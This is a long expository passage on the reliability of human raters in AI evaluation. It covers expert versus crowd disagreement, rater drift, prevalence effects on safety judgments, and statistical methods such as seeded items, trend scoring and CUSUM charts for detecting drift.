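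Expert benchmarks can show whether a rater follows a policy, but someone still has to decide whether the policy is right. In DICES, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. On 30%, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, while the reverse happened on only 4%. This gap would appear as expert severity in a model that set the crowd's average severity to zero, but as crowd leniency if the expert labels were the benchmark.

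A model can separate strictness from some differences in viewpoint. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people with similar backgrounds label 3,000 social media comments about immigration. Each person called between 379 and 1,575 of the comments racist. The model divided the ten people into two groups, whose underlying scores for the comments correlated at 0.60. Both groups included strict and lenient people, so strictness alone did not explain the division. The groups disagreed most often on political comments.

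An analyst could adjust for strictness within each group and report two scores per comment. But the model doesn't show that either group is correct, and ten people are too few to show that another panel would split the same way.

### Shifting a strict minority to the panel mean

Suppose ten raters score the same 100 chatbot answers for safety, from 1 to 5. Half the answers are about dieting and contain tips that could encourage an eating disorder. Two raters recognise the tips from experience and give those answers a 2. The other eight see ordinary diet advice and give the same answers a 4. All ten raters give the remaining answers a 4.

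The two raters average 3.0, the other eight average 4.0, and the panel mean is 3.8. A linear shift therefore adds 0.8 to the scores of the two and subtracts 0.2 from the scores of the eight:

| | Eight raters, raw | Two raters, raw | Eight raters, shifted | Two raters, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet answers | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Other answers | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| All answers | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

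If the developer sends every answer scoring below 2.5 to a specialist, it would send all 50 diet answers based on the raw scores but none based on the shifted scores. The shift also makes the two raters look unusually lenient on everything else.

Because all ten raters scored every answer, the shift leaves the panel averages at 3.6 for diet answers and 4.0 for the rest. The loss is greater if the evaluator later sends similar diet answers only to the two raters who understand the danger and all other answers only to the other eight. The raw gap between the two kinds of answer would then be 2 points, and the shift would reduce it to 1.

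If the analyst goes further and calculates a separate shift for each topic, every rater's average on diet answers becomes 3.6, and the two raters' warning disappears completely.

But the scores would look the same if the two raters wrongly objected to any mention of calories, so the evaluator needs other evidence to find out whether their warning is sound.

### Evidence that can separate error from disagreement

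The simplest check is to ask raters to judge some answers again without seeing their earlier scores. If the two raters sometimes give the same diet answer a 2 and sometimes a 4, their warnings are partly random. If they keep giving it a 2, their standard is stable, though it could still rest on a mistaken belief.

Written reasons help identify such beliefs. A doctor can assess a rater's claim that a particular tip encourages eating disorders. If the raters agree about the danger but differ over how much risk is acceptable, medical evidence won't settle the disagreement, and whoever sets the policy has to choose.

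In the dataset that Chew and colleagues analysed, four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their labels. Two months later, they assessed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. They sometimes rejected their own earlier explanations, which suggests errors even by their own standards. Some pairs of annotators accepted each other's explanations more often than expected from how strict they were overall, which suggests shared ways of interpreting the sentences. Chew and colleagues warn that a shared shortcut or the same training could also produce this pattern.

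Asking raters separate questions can make their answers easier to interpret. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked raters how harmful they found a generated image, how harmful others would find it, and why. Evaluators can also collect both policy judgments and opinions on the same outputs. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) analyses a dataset in which trained raters followed guidelines to label images safe or unsafe, while crowd raters scored perceived harm on a scale from 0 to 4.

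A difference between groups is more convincing if it appears again with new outputs and new raters from the same groups. But a group can share a prejudice as well as useful knowledge, so deciding which differences to keep takes a moral judgment that a rater model can't determine. Sachdeva and colleagues make such a judgment in their study of annotator identity. They recommend interventions to bring majority-group annotators closer to the sensitivity of targeted groups, but they reject sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy.

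An evaluator who wants to preserve disagreement should report the distribution of scores beside the average. The diet answers' average of 3.6 could come from ten raters who all had mild doubts, but "eight 4s and two 2s" shows that two people saw a serious problem. Small panels often miss such a minority. If 20% of potential raters recognise a danger, a random panel of three has a 51% chance of including none of them, and a panel of ten has an 11% chance. Extra raters are probably most useful for the more harmful prompts, since *PluriHarms* (2026) found the most disagreement at intermediate to high levels of harm.

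## How and why raters drift

Whether a rater's strictness is a mistake or a legitimate view, it has to stay the same for an evaluator to compare this month's scores with last month's, and it often changes. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, used "rater drift" only for a rater who gradually moves away from the shared criteria during a scoring session, and "scale instability" for raters who apply the criteria differently in different sessions. Later researchers use "rater drift" for both. The difference still matters because a break may help a tired rater but won't restore a standard that has changed since the last batch.

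### Types of drift

Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, describe three pairs of opposite drift patterns. The first is primacy, in which a rater starts out lenient and becomes stricter, and recency, in which the rater does the reverse (Erman Aslanoğlu and Şata, 2023, *Examining The Rater Drift in The Assessment of Presentation Skills*). The second is practice, which makes a rater's scores more accurate over time, and fatigue, which makes them less accurate. The third is centrality, in which scores move towards the middle of the scale, and extremity, in which they move towards its ends.

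In this invented example, a rater scores four outputs a week, and the outputs always deserve 2, 2, 4 and 4:

| Type of drift | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 4, 4 |
| Primacy | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
| Recency | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 5, 5 |
| Practice | 4, 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 3 | 2, 2, 4, 4 |
| Fatigue | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 3 | 4, 1, 3, 4 |
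| Growing centrality | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Growing extremity | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 5, 5 |

Only primacy and recency change the weekly average. In the other rows it is always 3, so a chart of averages would not show that the rater had stopped telling good outputs from bad ones.

The names "practice" and "fatigue" also imply a cause. A tired rater might become careless, but might also become lenient or give everything a 3. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition Examination*, avoid this problem by naming drift after the change seen in the scores, whether in severity, accuracy or the use of scale categories. Changes in accuracy are the hardest to detect. In the simulations by Wolfe and colleagues, the tests detected practice or fatigue more than half the time only when the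 effects were very large.

Changes in discrimination, the ability to tell levels of quality apart, may also do more damage than changes in severity. Park simulated both in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* and found that changes in severity hardly affected how accurately a model classified examinees' work, while changes in discrimination had a larger effect. But Park's models estimate severity and can allow for it. If an evaluator simply compares January's average with June's, a change in severity directly alters the result.

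### How much raters drift within a day

Clinical exams are convenient for studying drift because an examiner watches one candidate after another perform the same task. McLaughlin, Ainslie and colleagues (2009), in *The effect of differential rater function over time (DRIFT)*, followed 14 junior doctors through ten 12-minute stations, each with one examiner. Scores rose by 0.88 percentage points per time slot, or about eight points from the first slot to the last.

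Other exams have shown different patterns. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reviews one in which scores fell by 0.14% per station, leaving the last group of students 3.27% below the first. In another, scores fell at only one of 12 stations, possibly because of a single examiner. None of these studies could rule out a change in the students, who might improve as they warm up or do worse as they tire.

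Yeates and colleagues used data from an exam in which examiners scored videos of earlier students between live performances. Some examiners saw a given video early in their session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 points when they were among an examiner's first eight performances and 18.6 when they came later. The performances were identical, so the examiners must have become stricter.

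The difference of 1.3 points is about 6% of the scale, or 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is small for one student, but developers often compare systems whose scores differ by less. The result is tentative, because the scores for all live and video performances together showed no significant trend. The live scores may have varied too much for such a small effect to show.

### Drift over days, months and years

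Congdon and McQueen (2000) studied the scoring of primary school pupils' writing over seven days. According to Erman Aslanoğlu and Şata's summary, nine raters became more severe and one became more lenient, and the daily changes followed no general pattern. Erman Aslanoğlu and Şata also describe a 1990 study of exams that took four days to score, in which raters drifted on the clinical and English composition exams but not on the oral exam.

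Essays in the US Advanced Placement English Literature exam normally get only one rating each, so a change in a reader's scores could come from differences between the essays. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues therefore had experienced readers agree on scores for a set of benchmark essays, then gave copies to the other readers during live scoring. They also recorded when each reader started and finished each packet. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) reports that during scoring of the 2002 exam, some readers showed statistically significant changes in accuracy, while others changed how they used the scale categories. Statistically significant changes may still be too small to affect many students' results.

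Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, studied ratings from the clinical skills part of the US medical licensing exam. Because raters drifted, adjustments based on severity estimates from one point in time could lose much of their value over the following months, and some became counterproductive.

It is easy to see how. If a rater is 0.3 points too severe in January, the analyst adds 0.3 to their scores. By June the rater has become 0.1 points too lenient, so the same adjustment turns an error of 0.1 into one of 0.4. For a whole panel, let σ² be the variance in severity, equal at both times, and r the correlation between the raters' old and current severities. Then

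error variance without adjustment = σ²

error variance with the old adjustment = 2σ²(1 − r)

The old adjustment helps only when r is above 0.5. At r = 0.8 it reduces the error variance by 60%, but at r = 0.3 it increases it by 40%.

Severity can be unstable over longer periods too. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency weren't stable, so they were difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one year's exam to the next.

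Some large programmes have found little drift. Leckie and Baird found none among raters of a large English writing test for 14-year-olds, according to Erman Aslanoğlu and Şata. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable. In English, scorers became slightly more severe on short answers, while on essays they became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's scaled score was less than one point, on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points.

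The essay results are the most relevant to AI evaluation because they show that raters can drift in different directions on different dimensions. An overall score can hide this, because the changes partly cancel. Yeates and colleagues had exam ratings on five domains but tested only the total scores, and they note that drift within a domain could have gone undetected.

A panel's average score can stay stable even when individual raters drift a lot, because their changes can cancel out. Erman Aslanoğlu and Şata had 7th-grade students score their classmates' presentations over four days. Some students became stricter and others more lenient, but the group as a whole didn't change significantly. Individual drift still matters whenever different raters score different systems.

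### Learning and fatigue

New raters are still working out what the scale means, as Karpinska's English teachers were, so their first scores may not be comparable with later ones. Raters can also seem to become more severe as they learn. For example, a rater who gets better at spotting false claims will give lower factuality scores even if the outputs and the rater's standards stay the same.

Experience doesn't necessarily make raters agree more. Skar and Jølle studied a panel of writing assessors whose organisers expected long-term training to produce a shared way of reading texts. The first reliability estimates, in 2010, had shown large variation between raters, and Skar and Jølle still found large variation in their sample.

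Some indirect evidence points to fatigue. McLaughlin and colleagues reasoned that if tiredness made examiners more lenient, the effect should be larger at difficult stations. Scores did rise faster there, by 1.24 points per time slot compared with 0.52 at the easier stations. Leaving out the first two stations didn't remove the trend, so a brief warm-up period can't explain it. But they didn't measure how tired the examiners were, and the doctors may have improved more on the harder tasks.

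Tiredness might also explain why Yeates's examiners became stricter, but so might growing confidence. Examiners who are unsure of the standard can be reluctant to fail a student, and they may feel surer after seeing a dozen performances. An evaluator could test for fatigue by giving some raters a long break halfway through and checking whether their scores on a repeated set of outputs return to the earlier level.

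### The influence of the previous output

A contrast effect occurs when a good performance makes the next one look worse, or a bad performance makes the next one look better. Yeates and colleagues review three earlier experiments in which doctors assessed trainees. The effect was typically moderate, at about 0.6 standard deviations. In one experiment, the quality of the preceding performances explained 24% of the variation in scores, more than the 18% due to examiners' consistent strictness or leniency.

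Their own exam showed no contrast effect. Videos averaged 19.5 points after stronger performances and 18.9 after weaker ones. This difference wasn't significant, and a contrast effect would have lowered scores after stronger performances. The preceding performances were only about 11% to 13% of the scale better or worse than the video, which may have been too small a difference to affect scores.

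In Knowles and Lo's translation study, damaged sentences lowered the scores of the sentences after them, whereas a contrast effect would have raised those scores. Annotators may have become more suspicious of the whole document, or found the later sentences harder to understand.

If contrast does affect raters of AI outputs, it could hide progress. As a product improves, the answers that raters see before any given answer tend to be better, so that answer looks worse than it would have a year earlier. Shuffling old and new outputs together would mean that both follow answers of the same quality on average.

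### Feedback, new rules and new people

Supervisors can change raters' standards deliberately. In Hoskens and Wilson's *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (2001), leaders of scoring groups received severity estimates while their raters were marking essays for a Californian exam, then discussed the estimates with the raters. Over five successive periods, the raters drifted towards the mean.

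Feedback should move raters closer to the panel's mean, but such movement doesn't prove that feedback caused it. Some raters look extreme in the first period partly by chance, and their later estimates will tend to be closer to average anyway. Convergence also doesn't show that the mean was right, since most of the panel may have become too lenient.

The rules can also change. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) collected the rules of Reddit communities every week or two. Most edits only changed details such as punctuation or capitalization, but in a few cases moderators added rules that would affect their decisions. A moderator who followed a new rule would remove posts that had been acceptable the week before, without having drifted.

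In an AI evaluation, a rule can change without anyone editing the guidelines. For example, a rater might ask in a group chat whether a refusal can get full marks for safety, and a supervisor might say no. Raters who read the answer would then score refusals lower, while the others would score as before. A dated record of such answers would let an analyst distinguish the resulting change in scores from drift.

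Turnover can change a panel's average score even if no individual rater's standards change. Suppose five raters' scores are off by −0.3, −0.1, 0, +0.1 and +0.3 points, so the errors average zero. If someone who scores 0.4 points too low replaces the most lenient rater, the panel's average falls by 0.7/5, or 0.14 points. On a panel of two, the same replacement would lower it by 0.35 points. The gap between two raters can be especially large on a single dimension, as it was for the two reviewers of the AI interviewing agent.

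Turnover can also be selective. If strict raters are more likely to fail qualification tests, or to quit because careful checking takes them longer, the panel will become more lenient with every round of hiring.

### When the thing raters look for becomes rare

Raters may also change their standards because the mix of outputs changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening when clearly threatening faces became rare, and harmless requests as unethical when clearly unethical ones became rare. This widening of a category, called prevalence-induced concept change, occurred even when the researchers warned people about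 it and paid them to resist it.

That seems to contradict a large body of research on the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. The effect appears in airport screeners looking for weapons and radiologists looking for cancer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) investigated the contradiction and found that feedback was an important part of the explanation. People tend to widen the category when they don't learn whether each answer was right, and to narrow it when they do.

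Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested this on a more realistic task. They showed images of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, and asked them to identify blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. Blast cells made up half of the first 120 images but only 20% of the next 240. Everyone did the task once with feedback after each answer and once without.

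With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells when these were rare. The published averages imply that novices went from catching about 64% of them to about 40%. Professionals went from about 78% to 70%, so expertise reduced the effect but didn't remove it. This is probably because most of a person's mistakes are false alarms when blast cells are rare. Feedback points out these mistakes, and the person responds by reporting fewer cells as blasts, whether or not they are.

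Without feedback, neither group changed its standard significantly. The averages moved slightly towards concept change, as they did in *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions. Concept change has been most reliable in tasks without a clear right answer, such as deciding where blue begins. The low-prevalence effect has appeared more consistently across tasks and can occur without feedback if people already know the target is rare.

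Feedback also had a lasting effect. Novices who got feedback in the first half stayed reluctant to report blast cells in the second, although 50% of the images now showed them again. With no feedback to correct them, they hadn't readjusted after 120 images.

### What this means for safety and fluency raters

Safety ratings have some of the features that favour concept change. The boundary of "unsafe" is vague, and raters seldom find out whether an ordinary judgment was right. As a model improves and clearly harmful answers disappear, raters may start flagging answers they would once have passed. But raters may start to miss harmful answers if they know such answers are rare or hear about every false alarm.

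The two possibilities have very different effects on a safety statistic. In this invented example, the true share of unsafe answers falls from 10% to 2%:

| | Truly unsafe | Unsafe answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 90% | 3% | 11.7% |
| After, with the same standard | 2% | 90% | 3% | 4.7% |
| After, with a wider concept | 2% | 95% | 6% | 7.8% |
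| After, with more misses | 2% | 70% | 1% | 2.4% |

If the raters' concept of "unsafe" widens, a fivefold improvement looks like a fall of only a third. If they start to miss more unsafe answers, the total is very close to the truth, but 30% of the unsafe answers get through. A developer who looked only at the total would probably be most satisfied with this second panel, even though it had become the worst at catching unsafe answers.

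Telling raters when they are wrong can itself shift their standards. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who checked for fake IDs, found this shift when fakes were rare, and its results don't support feedback as a way to prevent misses. The mixture of examples probably matters more. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite evidence that a block with many targets and feedback makes people readier to report targets in the next block. A short practice round with many unsafe answers might therefore reduce misses in a long batch of mostly safe ones, but it could also increase false alarms.

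Because clumsy outputs are rare, raters scoring fluency may begin to treat a slightly awkward sentence as a serious fault. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci published in 1965, offers one explanation. It holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the worst and best they have seen, and partly by its rank among the others. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that the theory could predict the size and timing of the shift in people's colour categories.

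For example, an output might have a fluency of 80 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), so its position in the range is 0.8. If outputs are spread evenly, it is better than 80% of them, so its rank is also 0.8. With equal weight on both, the average is 0.8, which becomes 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the systems later improve until only 10% of outputs are worse than this one, its position in the range is still 0.8 but its rank falls to 0.1. The average is then 0.45, and the same text scores 2.8, which is 1.4 points lower than before.

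A real rater with clear anchors would probably change much less, because the anchors define a score of 4 without reference to other outputs. With vague labels such as "good" and "excellent", a rater is more likely to compare each output with whatever they have just read. Both predictions are extrapolated from judgments of dots, cells and skin lesions, so an evaluator should test them on a fixed set of outputs before relying on either.

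### Repeated ratings of machine-written text

The most direct way to check for drift is to have the same person score the same outputs again later. Suppose a rater rescores 20 outputs and changes ten scores by a point. If five go up and five go down, the rater is inconsistent but hasn't drifted. If all ten go down, the rater has become half a point more severe on average. Exact agreement is 50% in both cases, so the direction of the changes has to be reported along with percent agreement or kappa.

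Several of the studies already described include repeated judgments, but they provide little evidence about drift and cover the dimensions unevenly. WMT's kappas from 2007 show that people often changed their minds about the fluency and adequacy of old machine translations, but not whether they became stricter. Adequacy is the dimension closest to factuality. Karpinska's teachers reconsidered story ratings that included relevance, but there is no separate figure for it. Those ratings probably also overstate how often teachers change their minds, since the researchers picked scores on which the two teachers strongly disagreed. None of these studies repeated safety judgments.

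Knowles and Lo's translation annotators kept to steady score ranges, which is more encouraging. But they scored different translations, so a small change in severity could have gone unnoticed. They also gave a single score for all aspects of quality, so a rater could have become stricter about meaning and more lenient about style without a visible change in their scores.

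## Detecting drift while scoring is under way

To tell rater drift from a real change in the outputs, an evaluator needs raters to score something whose quality hasn't changed. That can be an output whose score experts agreed on beforehand, an output the same rater has already scored, or one from an earlier round. An expert can also rescore part of the raters' current work.

### Seeded items

A seeded item is an output whose score has already been agreed. The evaluator mixes seeded items into ordinary work without telling the raters, then compares each rater's scores with the agreed ones. Because the agreed scores stay fixed, this can reveal drift even if every rater drifts in the same direction. If the set includes both good and bad outputs, it can also reveal whether raters are increasingly scoring near the middle of the scale (centrality).

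Seeds can reveal drift only on the kinds of output they include. If they are all short answers, for instance, the evaluator won't learn that raters have stopped reading long ones to the end. Seeds also have to look like current work, since a rater who recognises one may take extra care with it.

Testing programmes use the results to decide whether to retrain raters, rescore their work or dismiss them, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*. *DARC* (2026) used a similar rule for human ratings of AI responses. About 10% of the items were checks, split between seeds and attention checks. The researchers excluded raters who strayed too far from the agreed scores, for example by scoring outside a set tolerance on more than 20% of the seeds, and reassigned their work.

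With few seeds, such a rule depends on luck as much as a short qualification test does. It also ignores the direction of the misses. A rater who has become 0.3 points stricter will seldom differ from an agreed score by more than a one-point tolerance, so the evaluator should also record the average difference from the agreed scores.

A small number of checks can also miss drift that comes and goes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines crowd workers who each labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. One worker who passed the attention checks improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, got worse in the second half and then partly recovered.

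### Repeated items

A rater can be given an item they have already scored, without being told that it is a repeat. Repeats need no agreed score, which makes them convenient for dimensions such as fluency. They show whether the rater has changed since the first rating, but not which score was right. A rater who remembers the first score may give it again, so the gap between ratings should be long enough for the rater to forget.

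*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how little a small set of repeats can establish. Two annotators labelled phrases from research papers, partly by whether they found them annoying, and unknowingly labelled 80 of them twice. The first annotator kept the same label for 61 of the repeats, and the second for 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it.

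The researchers used McNemar's test, which checks whether the labels that changed went one way more often than chance would explain. It found no drift in either annotator. But the second annotator changed only two labels, and the test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5% level. That annotator's share of "annoying" labels for one group of papers had also risen from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The items came in random order, so this rise looks like a change in the annotator.

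Repeats can also show that one part of a judgment is steadier than another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. Months later the expert divided the texts in much the same places but often chose different labels. The study covers only one reader, but its result is a good reason to analyse repeats separately for each dimension.

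### Second readings by an expert

An expert who rescores current outputs can catch problems that nobody thought to put in the seeds. NCES's *Backreading* (2008) describes the practice in NAEP, the US survey of what pupils know. Supervisors aim to check at least 5% of all scorers' work each day, starting with people who struggled in training. They begin early so they can correct mistakes before scorers repeat them.

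The expert may drift too, and if the expert and the raters become stricter together, their scores will still agree. An expert who can see the rater's score may also accept it too readily, as translators did with some of the false error marks in the re-annotation experiment. Hiding the rater's score avoids this second problem.

Ordinary raters can also check each other. NAEP has a second rater score 5% of responses in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones. This can reveal a rater whose scoring has drifted from the others', but not a drift that they all share.

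### Trend scoring

In trend scoring, current raters rescore outputs from an earlier round, and the evaluator compares the new scores with the old ones. This shows whether the panel's scoring as a whole has changed, including through turnover. Identifying which raters have drifted takes many more ratings, because each rater has to rescore enough old outputs.

NCES's *t statistics* describes a simple test that NAEP has used, which divides the average difference between new and old scores by its standard error. If the result was outside ±1.5, scoring stopped until the trainer and supervisor decided what to do, usually discussing responses with the raters or retraining them. With a large sample, this limit stops scoring in about 15% of comparisons where nothing has changed.

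The choice of old outputs can produce many more false alarms. Suppose that last year 10% of outputs got a 1 for safety and 90% got a 2. A second rater also scored them last year, turning 40% of the 1s into 2s and 4.4% of the 2s into 1s. These percentages balance, because out of 1,000 outputs 40 would go up and 40 would go down. Now suppose this year's raters behave in exactly the same way and rescore 200 of the old outputs:

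| Old outputs in the sample | 1s that become 2s | 2s that become 1s | Change in average | Same score both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as last year (20 and 180) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 92% |
| Half and half (100 and 100) | 40 | 4 | +0.18 | 78% |

In the half-and-half sample, the raters appear to have become much more lenient, with a t statistic of nearly 6, although their scoring has not changed. Agreement also drops by 14 points. For items with two or three score points, NCES wants agreement with the old scores to be within 8 percent of the earlier agreement between raters, so this sample would fail that check too.

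Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated rescoring checks for drift under 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 datasets for each. Ordinary paired tests gave far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of each original score, and usually too many when it combined equal and proportional sampling. They worked only when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original round.

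Their solution is to compare the raters separately for each original score. In the example, the analyst would take the outputs that first got a 1 and check how often last year's second raters gave them a 2, and how often this year's raters did. Both rates are 40%, so there is no sign of drift. The analyst then combines the results for the different scores. Weighting each score by how common it was originally worked slightly better than the other methods. These tests kept the false alarm rate at about 2% or lower on average, whatever the sampling design, and detected drift in 75% to 79% of the simulated datasets that contained it. They require second scores from the original round, so an evaluator who expects to use trend scoring should collect some from the start.

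A proportional sample is simpler, but it may contain hardly any of the rare scores. NAEP uses a mixed sample partly to have enough of them to diagnose problems and retrain raters. A safety evaluator would have the same reason to include extra unsafe outputs. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that reweighting a mixed sample to the original proportions gives the right expected values for agreement and the t statistic, but that the usual significance tests may still be wrong. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* finds that the choice of sample also distorts kappa and weighted kappa.

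A t-test also misses changes that leave the average unchanged. If 20 outputs move from 1 to 2 and another 20 move from 5 to 4, the raters have moved toward the middle of the scale, but the average difference is zero. Stuart's Q, a test of marginal homogeneity, compares how often each score occurs in the two rounds. In simulations, Sgammato and Donoghue (2018), in *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift*, found that Q had good power to detect such balanced shifts, while the t-test had little. Q also detected almost all the drift that the t-test did.

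They recommended Q at the time, but in their 2025 simulations it gave too many false alarms with equal or mixed samples, as did the t-test. Q also can't be calculated separately for each original score. For equal or mixed samples, one version of the newer tests squares the result for each score before summing the results, so a rise at the bottom of the scale can't cancel a fall at the top.

### Keeping old systems in the comparison

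An evaluator can also keep an old system running and have people judge its new answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website, did this. Visitors write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

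For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The same voters also became harsher about the same pairs, so turnover doesn't explain the rise. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than people who had arrived in 2023. But in 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner, so voters had raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing their minds about which model was better.

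The prompts were new each time, so harder questions could also have produced more bad answers. The increase remained after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, length, subject and difficulty, though they had only labels for these and not the prompt text. They also identified voters by internet address, which several people can share.

The models improved a great deal between May 2023 and August 2024, but voters' standards rose about as fast, so the change in standards did not show in the overall figures. Across all models, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end, even though a typical model from the end would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start.

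### How many seeds it takes

The number of seeds depends on the size of the shift and on how much a rater's errors vary. For a 5% two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting the shift,

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / shift)²

With a standard deviation of 0.8, detecting a shift of 0.3 points takes about 56 seeds if the evaluator already knows the rater's usual severity precisely. If the evaluator has to estimate severity in both periods, each period needs about 112 seeds, because both averages are uncertain.

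| Shift in points | Seeds against a known baseline | Outputs scored, at one seed in 20 | Seeds in each of two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 420 | 41 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 1,120 | 112 |
| 0.2 | 126 | 2,520 | 252 |
| 0.1 | 503 | 10,060 | 1,005 |

A rater who scores 50 outputs a day would take more than 22 working days to score 1,120 outputs. Drift that all raters share is much quicker to find, because 20 raters will together have scored 60 seeds by the time each has scored 60 outputs.

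Using the same seeds in both periods also reduces the number needed, because some of a rater's errors come from the output being scored and will recur. If the errors in the two periods correlate at 0.5, 56 seeds per period are enough instead of 112.

If half of the same 56 seeds deserve low scores and half deserve high ones, they can detect centrality that raises the rater's scores by 0.3 points on the low half and lowers them by 0.3 points on the high half. Detecting a loss of accuracy takes more seeds, about 80 if the standard deviation of the rater's errors has risen from 0.8 to 1.0.

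### Control charts

A control chart lets the evaluator check each batch of seeds as it comes in. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, plots each batch average against limits set three standard errors above and below the baseline. An unchanged rater will cross a limit about once in 370 batches, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. Omar (2010) introduced these charts for exam ratings in *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings*. The paper also introduced a matching chart for the standard deviation, which can reveal a rater who has become less consistent without becoming stricter.

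Shewhart charts catch sudden, large shifts well but are slow to catch small ones. With 16 seeds per batch, the standard error is 0.8/√16, or 0.2 points, so the limits are 0.6 points from the baseline. A rater who has drifted by 0.3 points will cross the limit only about once in 15 batches.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

To detect growing severity, let z_t be how far the batch average has fallen below the baseline, in standard errors. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from accumulating, and the alarm goes off when S passes a limit, h. SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL* gives 0.5 as the typical k, which suits a shift of one standard error, and uses 5 as the default for h. In this invented series, the rater becomes stricter from batch 5 onwards:

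| Batch | Points below baseline | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −0.06 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

The alarm comes at batch 9, although no single batch was close to three standard errors from the baseline. The sum was last at zero in batch 4, which suggests the drift began in batch 5. On average, a CUSUM with these settings takes about six batches to detect a 0.3-point drift. A second sum with the signs reversed detects growing leniency.

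After retraining a rater, the evaluator can restart the cumulative sum partway to the limit. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* cites calculations showing that this has little effect if the problem is gone and gives a faster alarm if it isn't.

### Eighty tests at once

With 20 raters and four dimensions, the evaluator runs 80 tests. At the 5% level, four will be significant on average even if nobody has drifted. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%.

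The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a p-value has to be below 0.05/80, or about 0.0006, to count as drift. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real drift much harder to detect. With 56 seeds, the chance of catching a 0.3-point shift falls from 80% to about 27%. Getting back to 80% would take about 130 seeds.

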